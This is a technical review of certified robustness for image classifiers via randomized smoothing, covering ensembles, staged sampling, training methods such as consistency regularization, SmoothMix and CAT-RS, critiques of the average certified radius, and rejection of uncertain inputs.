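The networks' outputs have to be averaged on each noisy copy before that copy's vote is counted. Suppose three networks each return A on 70% of noisy copies, independently. A majority of the three then returns A on 78.4% of copies, which raises R from 0.26 to 0.39 at σ = 0.5. Smoothing each network separately and averaging the three vote shares would still give 70%.

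Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* that smoothing a weighted average of networks gives the same scores as averaging the smoothed networks, and they cite this in support of ensembling. But this equality also means that the ensemble's average score for A on a given input can never exceed that of its best member. In their experiments, they certified the ensemble by counting votes rather than averaging scores, so the equality does not explain the gains they found.

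### Certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Horváth and colleagues tested ten ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 and three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using 500 images from each dataset, 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. Each table cell gives the result for a single network, then for the ensemble. "Consistency" training rewards stable predictions under noise, and SmoothAdv is adversarial training of the smoothed classifier.

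| Data and noise level | Training | ACR | r = 0.5 (%) | r = 1.0 (%) | r = 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Noise-augmented | 0.535 → 0.648 | 42.2 → 49.8 | 22.0 → 29.8 | 10.8 → 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Consistency | 0.708 → 0.756 | 48.8 → 49.4 | 36.0 → 38.6 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 0.707 → 0.730 | 46.0 → 45.8 | 37.2 → 38.8 | 28.0 → 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 0.844 → 0.855 | 38.0 → 38.2 | 32.2 → 32.6 | 25.0 → 25.8 |
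| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | Consistency | 1.022 → 1.108 | 39.8 → 40.2 | 35.0 → 37.2 | 29.4 → 34.0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 1.011 → 1.065 | 38.6 → 36.0 | 33.8 → 34.0 | 29.8 → 30.0 |

According to the paper's summary, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks improve on their strongest member's average certified radius by 5% to 21%, with record radii of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. The 21% gain comes from plain noise-augmented training. For SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, the gain was 3% at σ = 0.5 and 1% at σ = 1.0, both below the claimed range. The SmoothAdv ensemble at σ = 1.0 set the CIFAR-10 record, which is therefore due far more to SmoothAdv than to ensembling.

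Ensembling thus helps least when training has already made the networks stable under noise. In the simple formula, the relative gain depends only on the correlation c, so a smaller s alone would not reduce that gain. Perhaps such training also makes the networks' remaining errors more alike.

Under ordinary noise-augmented training, the gains from ensembling are too large to be due to chance. Fifty individual ResNet-20 networks had a mean ACR of 0.435, and ten ensembles of five had a mean of 0.499, with a standard deviation below 0.005 in both groups. Model size does not explain the gains either, since an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks outperformed a single ResNet-110 with only 47% as many parameters.

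A fair comparison should also give the single network as much computation as the ensemble, for example a million samples against 100,000 for an ensemble of ten. With noise-augmented training at σ = 0.5, the extra samples left the single network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 unchanged at 42.2%, while the ensemble reached 49.8%. With consistency training, the extra samples raised the single network's ACR from 0.708 to 0.752, close to the ensemble's 0.756, but the single network still certified fewer images at radius 1.0 (36.4% against 38.6%). The ACR is misleading here because much of the rise comes from images with nearly unanimous votes, whose radii the smaller sample had capped at about 1.9.

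In 2021, the best ensemble certified a record 60.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, using consistency training and σ = 0.25. Carlini and colleagues later reached 65.5% with a diffusion denoiser and a fine-tuned classifier.

An ensemble can also combine denoisers. Horváth and colleagues placed four pretrained denoisers in front of one standard classifier and averaged the outputs, which raised the ACR from 0.378 to 0.445 at σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose from 19.2% to 29.0%, but accuracy at radius 0 fell slightly, from 76.4% to 75.2%. The experiment used older denoisers, so it doesn't show how much a diffusion model would gain.

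### Sampling in stages

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took about 4 hours with one ResNet-110 and 41 hours with ten. To reduce this, Horváth and colleagues fix the radius r in advance and ask only whether each image reaches it. The top-class probability must then be at least Φ(r/σ). After the usual pilot sample, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on p_A.
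2. If the lower bound reaches Φ(r/σ), certify the image at radius r.
3. If the upper bound is below Φ(r/σ), abstain, since more samples would be unlikely to help.
4. Otherwise, discard these copies and repeat with 1,000 fresh ones, then 10,000, then 120,000. Abstain if the last stage does not certify the image.

Each of the four stages could certify an image wrongly, so each may use only a quarter of the permitted error rate α. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000, which keeps the largest certifiable radius about the same despite this stricter limit.

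At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, for example, p_A must be at least Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. If all 100 copies in the first stage agree, the lower bound on p_A is (0.001/4)^(1/100) ≈ 0.92, and the image is certified at that stage. At r = 0.75, p_A must be at least Φ(3) ≈ 0.9987. Even if 1,000 copies all agree, the bound is only 0.992, so no image can be certified before the third stage.

Staged sampling reduces the number of samples by a smaller factor as the radius grows. For ten consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, the average number of samples fell by a factor of 55 at radius 0.25, 18 at radius 0.5 and 5.7 at radius 0.75.

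A second shortcut, K-consensus, runs the networks in order of their accuracy under noise and stops if the first K agree on a label. With K = 5, the two shortcuts together reduced the ensemble's certification time at radius 0.25 from 41 hours to about 37 minutes. That is less time than a single network needs with the standard procedure. With staged sampling, however, a single consistency-trained ResNet-110 needs only about 7 minutes, so the ensemble still takes roughly five times as long.

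Staged sampling tests only whether an image can be certified at a given radius r, so it can't produce the individual radii needed to compute an average certified radius (ACR). Voráček describes the underlying trade-off between the sample size and two error rates: the chance of certifying an image that is not robust and the chance of failing to certify one that is. His confidence sequences need no fixed stages.

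### Weighted and mixed ensembles

Liu, Feng and colleagues were the first to combine ensembles with smoothing. They freeze the trained networks and learn one weight per network by minimising the classification loss on noisy images, so that a poor member gets little weight. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of eight ResNet-110 networks trained with noise augmentation had an ACR of 0.691, compared with 0.581 for its best member, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 24.9% to 32.6%. On ImageNet at the same noise level, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks raised the ACR from 0.727 to 0.816.

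Horváth and colleagues declined to compare their figures with those of Liu, Feng and colleagues because, they argued, the earlier method gives no high-confidence certificate for an individual input. That seems too harsh. Liu, Feng and colleagues' theory of optimal weights does concern averages over a dataset, but they state that they certified every result with Cohen's procedure, using 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. This procedure gives a valid certificate for each image when the whole ensemble is the base classifier.

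The gains were again smaller for networks trained for robustness. With MACER, Zhai and colleagues' training method for directly enlarging certified radii, ensembling three small networks at σ = 1.0 raised the ACR only from 0.793 to 0.796, and ensembling six raised it to 0.816.

An ensemble can even do worse than a single network. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, propose two low-cost approaches. One is AdvMacer, which applies MACER's objective to adversarial examples, and the other is an ensemble that may mix networks from different training methods. Their ACR values for 500 CIFAR-10 images were:

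| Base classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |
| Three AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| One AdvMacer, two SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| Two AdvMacer, one MACER | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.801 |
| One AdvMacer, two MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 |

At σ = 0.5, both ensembles with MACER networks had a lower ACR than a single AdvMacer network, though their accuracy on clean images was at least five points higher. Liu, Hoang and colleagues suggest that an ensemble may fail when the covariance between different networks' gaps is larger than the variance of each network's own gap. Under their definitions, this cannot happen, because a covariance never exceeds the larger of the two variances.

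A weaker member is a more likely reason for an ensemble to have a smaller radius. Suppose one network has a mean gap of 1 and another a mean gap of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5. Their average has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so its radius is 1.73σ, compared with 2σ for the better network alone. Similarly, Horváth and colleagues found that combining one SmoothAdv and one consistency-trained network gave an ACR of 0.572, higher than either alone, but adding a weaker MACER network lowered it to 0.567.

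Liu, Hoang and colleagues also derive, for each input, the weights on two networks that minimise the variance of the gap. These weights raised the ACR to 0.576, from 0.572 with equal weights, and increased certification time from 18 to 26 seconds per image. Eight extra seconds is far too little to recompute the weights for every noisy copy. If they are computed once per image, the certificate has the same weakness as Delattre's choice of temperature, because an attacked image could receive different weights.

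*CEAR* (2026) compared several ways of combining the networks' outputs and found that none was always best. A geometric mean worked best when the networks' predictions were stable, but a robust weighted average did relatively better as uncertainty grew. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 39% for a single smoothed network, 50% for the weighted ensemble of Liu, Feng and colleagues, and 55% for a version with the geometric mean. An unweighted geometric mean of softmax probabilities always picks the same label as an average of logits, so averaging logits may already give much of this advantage.

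### The average and the disagreement

The certified radius depends on the label the average gives, not on how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks have gaps of 1, 1 and 1 on a noisy copy, or 4, 1 and −2. The average is 1 in both cases, so A gets the vote. An uncertainty estimator would give the second case a much higher uncertainty, since one network scores another label above A, but the certificate would be the same. The results above are therefore evidence for ensembling and not for uncertainty estimation as such, since an ensemble could have equally large radii even if its disagreement were useless for spotting errors.

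Differences between the networks matter because their errors cancel only if c is below 1. The cancellation doesn't require estimating those differences for an input or turning them into a score.

The networks' confidence also contributes little to the gain. Horváth and colleagues had each of ten networks cast one vote per noisy copy, regardless of its confidence. With noise-augmented training at σ = 0.25, this raised the ACR from 0.450 to 0.529. Averaging logits raised it to 0.541, so voting kept 87% of the gain. With consistency training, voting kept 76%. They also learned a weight for each network's logits, which amounts to giving each network its own temperature. This is one way calibration could affect the votes, but the ACR was 0.538, slightly lower than with equal weights.

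Yang and colleagues (2022), who also studied diversity among the members of certified ensembles, proposed a rule that relies more heavily on confidence. Their max-margin ensemble uses the prediction of whichever network has the largest margin. In the test by Liu, Hoang and colleagues, two networks combined this way had an ACR of 0.567, compared with 0.572 for plain averaging and 0.554 for one network. The difference between the two rules is too small to rank them on 500 images, but the result gives no sign that relying on the most confident network improves on averaging.

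K-consensus is the only technique here that uses disagreement between networks. It runs the remaining networks only when the first K differ, which speeds up certification but does not enlarge the certified radius. For ten consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first two agreed made certification 3.25 times as fast and lowered the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.583 to 0.576. Requiring five to agree made it 1.6 times as fast and left the ACR at 0.583.

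## Training smoothed classifiers with confidence

Ensembling raises the top-class probability p_A by averaging several networks, but training can also raise it in a single network. A smoothed classifier's confidence in its prediction is p_A, and its certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so for a fixed noise level σ, higher confidence means a larger radius. Training that makes the correct label more frequent under noise therefore also makes the prediction more robust. In an ordinary network, high confidence does not guarantee robustness, since the network can assign a softmax probability of 0.99 to its prediction for an image very close to an adversarial example.

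Gradient descent cannot raise p_A directly because p_A is estimated by counting predicted labels, and a small change in the weights usually leaves every label in the sample unchanged. Three methods from one research group replace the count with a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. Here F(x) denotes the base classifier's softmax probabilities and F̂(x) their average over the noise. Plain noise-augmented training minimises the cross-entropy −ln F_y(x + ε), where y is the true label and ε is the noise. Each method adds to this loss or changes it.

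### Consistency regularization

In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin start from a simple observation. If F gives the same output on every noisy copy of an input, every copy gets the same label and p_A is 1. They therefore penalise variation under noise:

L = E[ CE(F(x + ε), y) + λ · CE(F(x + ε), F̂(x)) ],

where CE(p, q) = −Σ q_k ln p_k and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term has two parts,

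E[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε))] + H(F̂(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each prediction lies from the average, and H is the entropy of the average.

Suppose a network predicts (0.9, 0.1) on one noisy copy and (0.5, 0.5) on another. The average is (0.7, 0.3) and the penalty is 0.73, of which 0.12 comes from the disagreement and 0.61 from the entropy. Predicting (0.7, 0.3) on both copies would remove the 0.12. Without the entropy part, a network could also keep the penalty low by predicting nearly equal probabilities for all labels. Jeong and Shin observed this drift when they used the divergence alone with a large λ.

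A smoothed classifier can have a large certified radius even if the network is not very confident on each noisy copy of the input. Its predictions only need to be consistent, because certification counts how often each class is predicted and ignores the softmax scores. For one handwritten digit from MNIST, consistency training produced lower softmax confidence than other methods, but the confidence varied less under noise.

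Training needs only two noisy copies of each image. It took 8.7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.6 for noise-augmented training and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. An older method, stability training, uses a similar penalty but compares noisy predictions with the prediction on the clean image. Stability training did not improve average certified radius (ACR) at σ = 0.5. Jeong and Shin attribute this to requiring the network to do well on clean images too.

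The penalty does not depend on the true label, so weighting it too heavily favours predictions that are stable but wrong. On MNIST with λ = 40, training often produced a classifier with the largest possible certified radius for every input but accuracy no better than guessing.

### SmoothMix

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, looked for overconfidence near each training image by attacking a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5. On clean images, the true label received 66% of the votes on average. On images attacked to a distance of 2, it received 24%, and the strongest wrong label received 60%. At distance 5, the strongest wrong label received 82%, so the classifier was more confident about these attacked images than about the originals. Some of the attacked images had come to resemble another class, while others had only lost the features of their own.

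An overconfident wrong label on another image can reduce the radius at x. If an image at distance d from x has a wrong label with certified radius R′, that label holds throughout the ball of radius R′ around that image, so the true radius at x cannot exceed d − R′.

SmoothMix moves from x in a few gradient steps towards higher loss, without an explicit limit on the distance, and reaches an image x̃. It then trains on points between the two:

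x_mix = (1 − u)x + u x̃, y_mix = (1 − u)F̂(x) + u(1/C, …, 1/C),

where C is the number of labels and u is random between 0 and ½. If ten labels are possible and F̂(x) gives A a probability of 0.8, the target for A is 0.45 halfway along the line. The total loss is the noise-augmented loss plus η times the cross-entropy on the mixed points, with η = 5 on CIFAR-10. Stopping halfway avoids teaching the network that x̃ is unrecognisable when it may still show the original class. An optional variant replaces x with the image after one attack step, which adds some adversarial training at little extra cost.

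The distant images alone cannot explain small radii. At σ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 search can reach images up to a distance of 4 from x. Even a unanimous wrong vote at that distance would have a certified radius of only about 1.9. This leaves room for a radius of 2.1 at x, which is more than 100,000 samples can certify. The points nearer x, which the training also covers, probably matter more, although restricting the search on MNIST reduced the gain.

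Jeong, Park and colleagues call the result "confidence-calibrated". Their evidence is that one must move further towards the adversarial image before the predicted label changes. This is different from showing that confidence matches accuracy. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training also lowers confidence on attacked images, but its purpose is to reject them.

### Confidence-aware training

In *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023) make the loss depend on how confident the classifier is about each training image. Their method, CAT-RS, draws M noisy copies of each image, usually four, and computes the fraction p̂ that the base classifier labels correctly.

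If p̂ is low, some noisy copies may be too degraded to recognise, and forcing the network to fit them could make it memorise noise. CAT-RS therefore draws a number K from the binomial distribution Bin(M, p̂), raises it to 1 if it is 0, and trains only on the K copies with the smallest losses:

L_low = (1/M) × (sum of the K smallest cross-entropies).

If p̂ is close to 1, ordinary training rarely meets a noisy copy that causes an error. CAT-RS looks for such copies by shifting each noise sample εᵢ within a small distance ρ, and trains on the worst one:

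L_high = max over i and ‖εᵢ* − εᵢ‖ ≤ ρ of KL(F(x + εᵢ*), ŷ).

The target ŷ is a vector of vote shares from another smoothed classifier, so that harder images get softer targets. The 2022 version of *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* specifies that this second classifier uses σ = 0.25 regardless of the noise level of the classifier being trained.

The full loss is

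L = L_low + λ · 1[K = M] · L_high.

With four copies, K equals M with probability p̂⁴. An image therefore gets the worst-case loss every time if all four copies are classified correctly, 32% of the time if three are, and 6% of the time if two are. Training thus promotes robustness mainly on images that the classifier already handles well.

### Gains over noise-augmented training

Jeong, Kim and Shin compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, using 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. Certified accuracies are in per cent.

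| σ | Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise-augmented | 0.424 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 0.552 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Noise-augmented | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 0.720 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 |
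| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 0.737 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Noise-augmented | 0.511 | 47.1 | 33.8 | 22.1 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 0.756 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix | 0.773 | 45.1 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 17.2 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |

The gains over noise-augmented training are largest at large radii, but accuracy at radius 0 usually falls. On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS raised the ACR from 0.875 to 1.071 and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 19% to 27%, while accuracy at radius 0 stayed at 44%. On CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur and other ordinary corruptions, it raised mean accuracy from 64.4% to 70.1%, compared with 68.8% for MACER.

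The differences among the three methods are less certain. SmoothMix's claimed improvement in ACR over consistency training at σ = 0.5, from 0.720 to 0.737, depends on the λ chosen for consistency training. Jeong and Shin had already reported 0.737 with λ = 20. Their model has the same ACR as SmoothMix, but it certified more images at radius 1.5 (27.0% against 25.7%) and labelled fewer correctly at radius 0 (59.0% against 61.8%).

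### Objections to the average certified radius

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, want the field to stop using average certified radius (ACR). They reviewed thirteen papers on smoothing from leading conferences. Ten of these customised their model and claimed a new state of the art, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without showing an improvement at every radius.

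They begin with a classifier that returns the same label for every input. All noisy copies agree, so p_A is 1 everywhere. If K labels are possible and the constant label is the most common one, it is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and

ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where N is the number of samples. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. With enough samples, this useless classifier beats any given ACR.

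On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, a constant classifier has an ACR of only 0.19. It would need roughly 10⁵² samples per image to match CAT-RS's 0.757, so the theorem does not undermine existing ten-class comparisons.

With two equally common labels, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. At σ = 1, Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which mislabels half the inputs, with one that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct label on every input and so mislabels none. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), falls behind with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and leads again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). With 100,000 samples, its ACR is about 1.9, against about 1.3 for the other classifier.

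ACR favours easy inputs because the certified radius rises steeply as the confidence p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about 0.7σ. An input with p_A below one half contributes nothing until it passes one half, and it must reach 0.76 to contribute as much as that increase. Near the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can certify, a small increase in p_A adds over a thousand times as much radius as the same increase near one half.

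To see whether training methods share this bias, Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of p_A over CIFAR-10 for each method. Compared with noise-augmented training, the leading methods give more inputs a p_A close to 1, but also more a p_A close to 0 and more a p_A below one half. The group also compared how strongly easy inputs (p_A above one half) and hard inputs (p_A below one half) affect the network's weights, as measured by average gradient size. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for noise-augmented training, 0.78 for consistency training, 0.99 for SmoothMix and 4.28 for CAT-RS. They worry that a face-recognition system could score well on ACR while never learning certain difficult faces.

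CAT-RS favors easy inputs by design. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that relaxing the training objective on low-confidence images protects accuracy on them. Their table supports this only relative to some other robust training methods. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS labels slightly more images correctly than SmoothMix but fewer than noise-augmented training.

### Copying the gains with easy images

Sun and colleagues then tried to reproduce the progress in ACR by deliberately favouring easy images. Partway through noise-augmented training, they discarded the images with the lowest p_A. They sampled the remaining images more often if their certified radius was larger, and searched for noise of unchanged length that would make the base classifier fail. On CIFAR-10 this gave ACRs of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels. Over three runs, the mean at σ = 0.25 was 0.561, just below the 0.562 of CAT-RS,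 although they claim to beat every earlier method. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. On ImageNet, a version without the resampling achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier gain in ACR.

At σ = 0.5, most of the loss in accuracy at radius 0 came with the noise search, which trains the network to classify easy images correctly under increasingly hard noise. Discarding and resampling alone, which makes training ignore hard images, left that accuracy almost unchanged (68.5% against 68.7%). It also raised the ACR from 0.562 to 0.672 and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.7% to 32.4%. Adding the noise search raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 38.9% but cut accuracy at radius 0 to 59.3%. At σ = 1.0, discarding and resampling did lower accuracy at radius 0, by 2.7 percentage points.

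### Gains at fixed radii

As an alternative to ACR, Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first and reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels. Their CIFAR-10 figures, arranged this way, are:

| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
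| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| Easy-image training | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |

The gains remain at radius 0.5 and above, and at radius 1.0 they are 12 to 15 points. At radius 0.25 they shrink to between 0.7 and 1.4 points, and at radius 0 all three methods do worse than noise-augmented training. The baseline is also stronger than in the earlier papers, because Sun and colleagues trained it with four noisy copies per image, the number CAT-RS uses. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, this raised the baseline from 42.2% to 50.0%, so nearly half of CAT-RS's lead in the original table came from a weak baseline.

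The objection is weaker on ImageNet. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matches noise-augmented training at radius 0 and beats it at every larger radius that Sun and colleagues report. The margins at small radii are too small to be meaningful on 500 images, but there is no sign that CAT-RS lost accuracy in exchange for its gains at large radii.

Sun and colleagues concede that these methods have made real progress at large radii. Earlier researchers had partly recognized the weakness. In 2021, Jeong, Park and colleagues noted that correctly labelling more images with very small radii adds little to ACR, and they used certified accuracy to distinguish between models with similar ACR.

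To compare models across sample sizes, Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the whole distribution of p_A, so that readers can calculate certified accuracy for other values of N and α. They count one model as better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has at least as many inputs with p_A above the threshold. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix by this standard. No method beats noise-augmented training, which has the most inputs above thresholds between 0.5 and about 0.65.

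### Confidence and uncertainty

CAT-RS comes closest to using an uncertainty estimate, because it uses p̂ to choose the loss for each image. But p̂ is a four-sample estimate of the same probability that certification later estimates with 100,000 samples. Computing p̂ also requires the true label, so it cannot serve as an uncertainty score for a new input. The soft target ŷ adds information from another model about how hard each image is, but this information also consists of vote shares under noise. Jeong, Kim and Shin found that the worst-case loss was still effective when they replaced ŷ with the network's own average prediction.

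The disagreement term in consistency training measures a network's sensitivity to noise. It resembles a measure of epistemic uncertainty because it compares several predictions with their average, as mutual information does for an ensemble, but these predictions come from one set of weights and differ only in the noise added to the input. A network can be insensitive to noise on an image unlike anything in its training data, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty. SmoothMix's uniform target imposes a rule that confidence should fall along the line from the original image to the adversarial one, so it doesn't estimate uncertainty either.

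Larger radii and better calibration can also require different values of p_A. For an image that 60% of annotators call a cat, a calibrated smoothed classifier would have a confidence of about 0.6 in "cat", which gives a certified radius of only 0.13 at σ = 0.5. If the test set labels the image a cat, a classifier that returns "cat" on every noisy copy achieves the largest radius and the highest ACR.

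## Rejecting uncertain inputs inside a smoothed classifier

Training changes how the base classifier votes. Another option is for it to cast no vote on noisy copies for which its uncertainty is high. This is a form of rejection, where a classifier gives no label because an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. (Abstention, by contrast, means that too few noisy copies support one label.) Researchers first used rejection to detect attacks, without proof that it would work.

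### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

By 2017, most published defences had failed to classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect them instead. Feinman and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout. They expected a natural image to keep its label whichever units dropout switched off, and an adversarial image to change label more often, so they rejected images whose predictions varied too much between passes. On MNIST, this caught 96% of the images made by two older attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

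Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others. The dropout detector still caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when they used a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it. But an attacker who knew how the detectors worked could defeat all ten, and got past the dropout detector 98% of the time.

Dropout still forced the attacker to make larger changes. The mean l2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes became almost visible, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where people still could not see them. A second detector from Feinman and colleagues, which measured how typical an image's features were of the training data, did not work at all on CIFAR-10. It rated the attacked image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization,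 which smoothing also uses, the most promising direction for future work.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, prepared the network for an informed attacker during training. Ordinary adversarial training demands high confidence in the true label everywhere within the attack limit ε. It says nothing about what should happen beyond that limit, and confident errors often begin just outside it. Stutz and colleagues instead train the network to lose confidence as an attacked image moves away from the original. For K labels and an adversarial perturbation δ, the target is

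λ · (the true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every label), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

Here ‖δ‖ is the l∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ρ is 10. With ten labels, the target probability of the true label is 1 for the original image, 0.41 for a perturbation a tenth of the maximum size, and 0.10 for one half the maximum size. The network should then also be uncertain about larger perturbations and other kinds of attack. At test time, the classifier rejects any image whose highest softmax probability is below a threshold, chosen so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

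They attacked each image with up to seven methods and many restarts, and kept the worst result. Most of the methods tried to make the network as confident as possible in a wrong label. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels among the attacked images that the classifier accepted. The l∞ attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, about 8 of 255 grey levels, and both kinds of adversarial training used these attacks. The l2 attacks had a limit of 2, and none of the networks had been trained on them.

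| Method | SVHN, l∞ | SVHN, l2 | CIFAR-10, l∞ | CIFAR-10, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial training | 56.0 | 99.4 | 62.7 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 73.0 | 78.1 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 39.1 | 29.0 | 68.4 | 52.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector rejects images whose features are far from those of the training data. Confidence-calibrated training did better than the other methods against the new attack, though on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than adversarial training against the familiar attack. It was also more accurate on clean images. Of the clean CIFAR-10 images it accepted, it mislabeled 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for adversarial training.

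Stutz and colleagues explain this advantage with a problem that has only two inputs, which lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. Adversarial training pushes the model to be confident in both labels at both points, so the model misclassifies the rarer input. With confidence-calibrated training, the model learns to have little confidence in the wrong label at each point and can classify both inputs correctly.

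More than half of the accepted CIFAR-10 images still had wrong labels under attack, and the true figures may be higher, because a network that is hard to attack can look safer than it is. On SVHN, the most successful of 84 attack runs produced an error of 23.6% against confidence-calibrated training, while all 84 together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

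### Rejecting noisy copies before the vote

The base classifier can reject single noisy copies of an input, and the smoothed classifier can reject the input as a whole. *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses only the first kind of rejection. It builds on *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), in which Salman and colleagues trained special denoisers. The pretrained classifier is often quite uncertain about the denoised images, which lowers its accuracy even without an attack.

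One likely cause is that the denoiser sometimes adds content that was not in the original image. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) shows denoised ImageNet images that no longer match their original labels, and therefore argues against fine-tuning the classifier on all denoised images in the same way.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues add a "rejector", a small extra classifier that determines whether the vote from each noisy copy of the input counts. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the most remaining votes and never rejects an input itself.

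This also gives a better bound on the runner-up. Cohen's shortcut allows a single rival a share of 1 − p_A. If the rejector removes a share p_v of the copies, the rival can have at most 1 − p_A − p_v, and the certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A − p_v)).

Suppose σ = 0.25 and label A gets 60% of the votes, so the shortcut certifies a radius of 0.063. A rejector removes 20% of the copies, most of which had voted against A. This leaves A with 55% of the original votes and the other labels with 25%, and the radius grows to 0.100. If the rejector instead removed the same number of copies at random, A would have 48% and the others 32%, and the radius would shrink to 0.052. The gain therefore depends on whether the rejector can detect wrong votes.

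On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report considerably higher accuracy on clean images, especially at medium and large noise levels, with no loss of robustness. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, notes that the gains appeared with two different denoisers. Since the improvement was mainly in clean accuracy, the rejector seems to have helped most by letting the correct label win votes it would otherwise have lost. The claim does not extend to larger radii for images that were already classified correctly.

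### An "uncertain" label

Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, let the smoothed classifier reject too. They compute an uncertainty score u(x) from the base classifier f, choose a threshold θ, and define a new base classifier:

f*(x) = f(x) if u(x) < θ, and "uncertain" otherwise.

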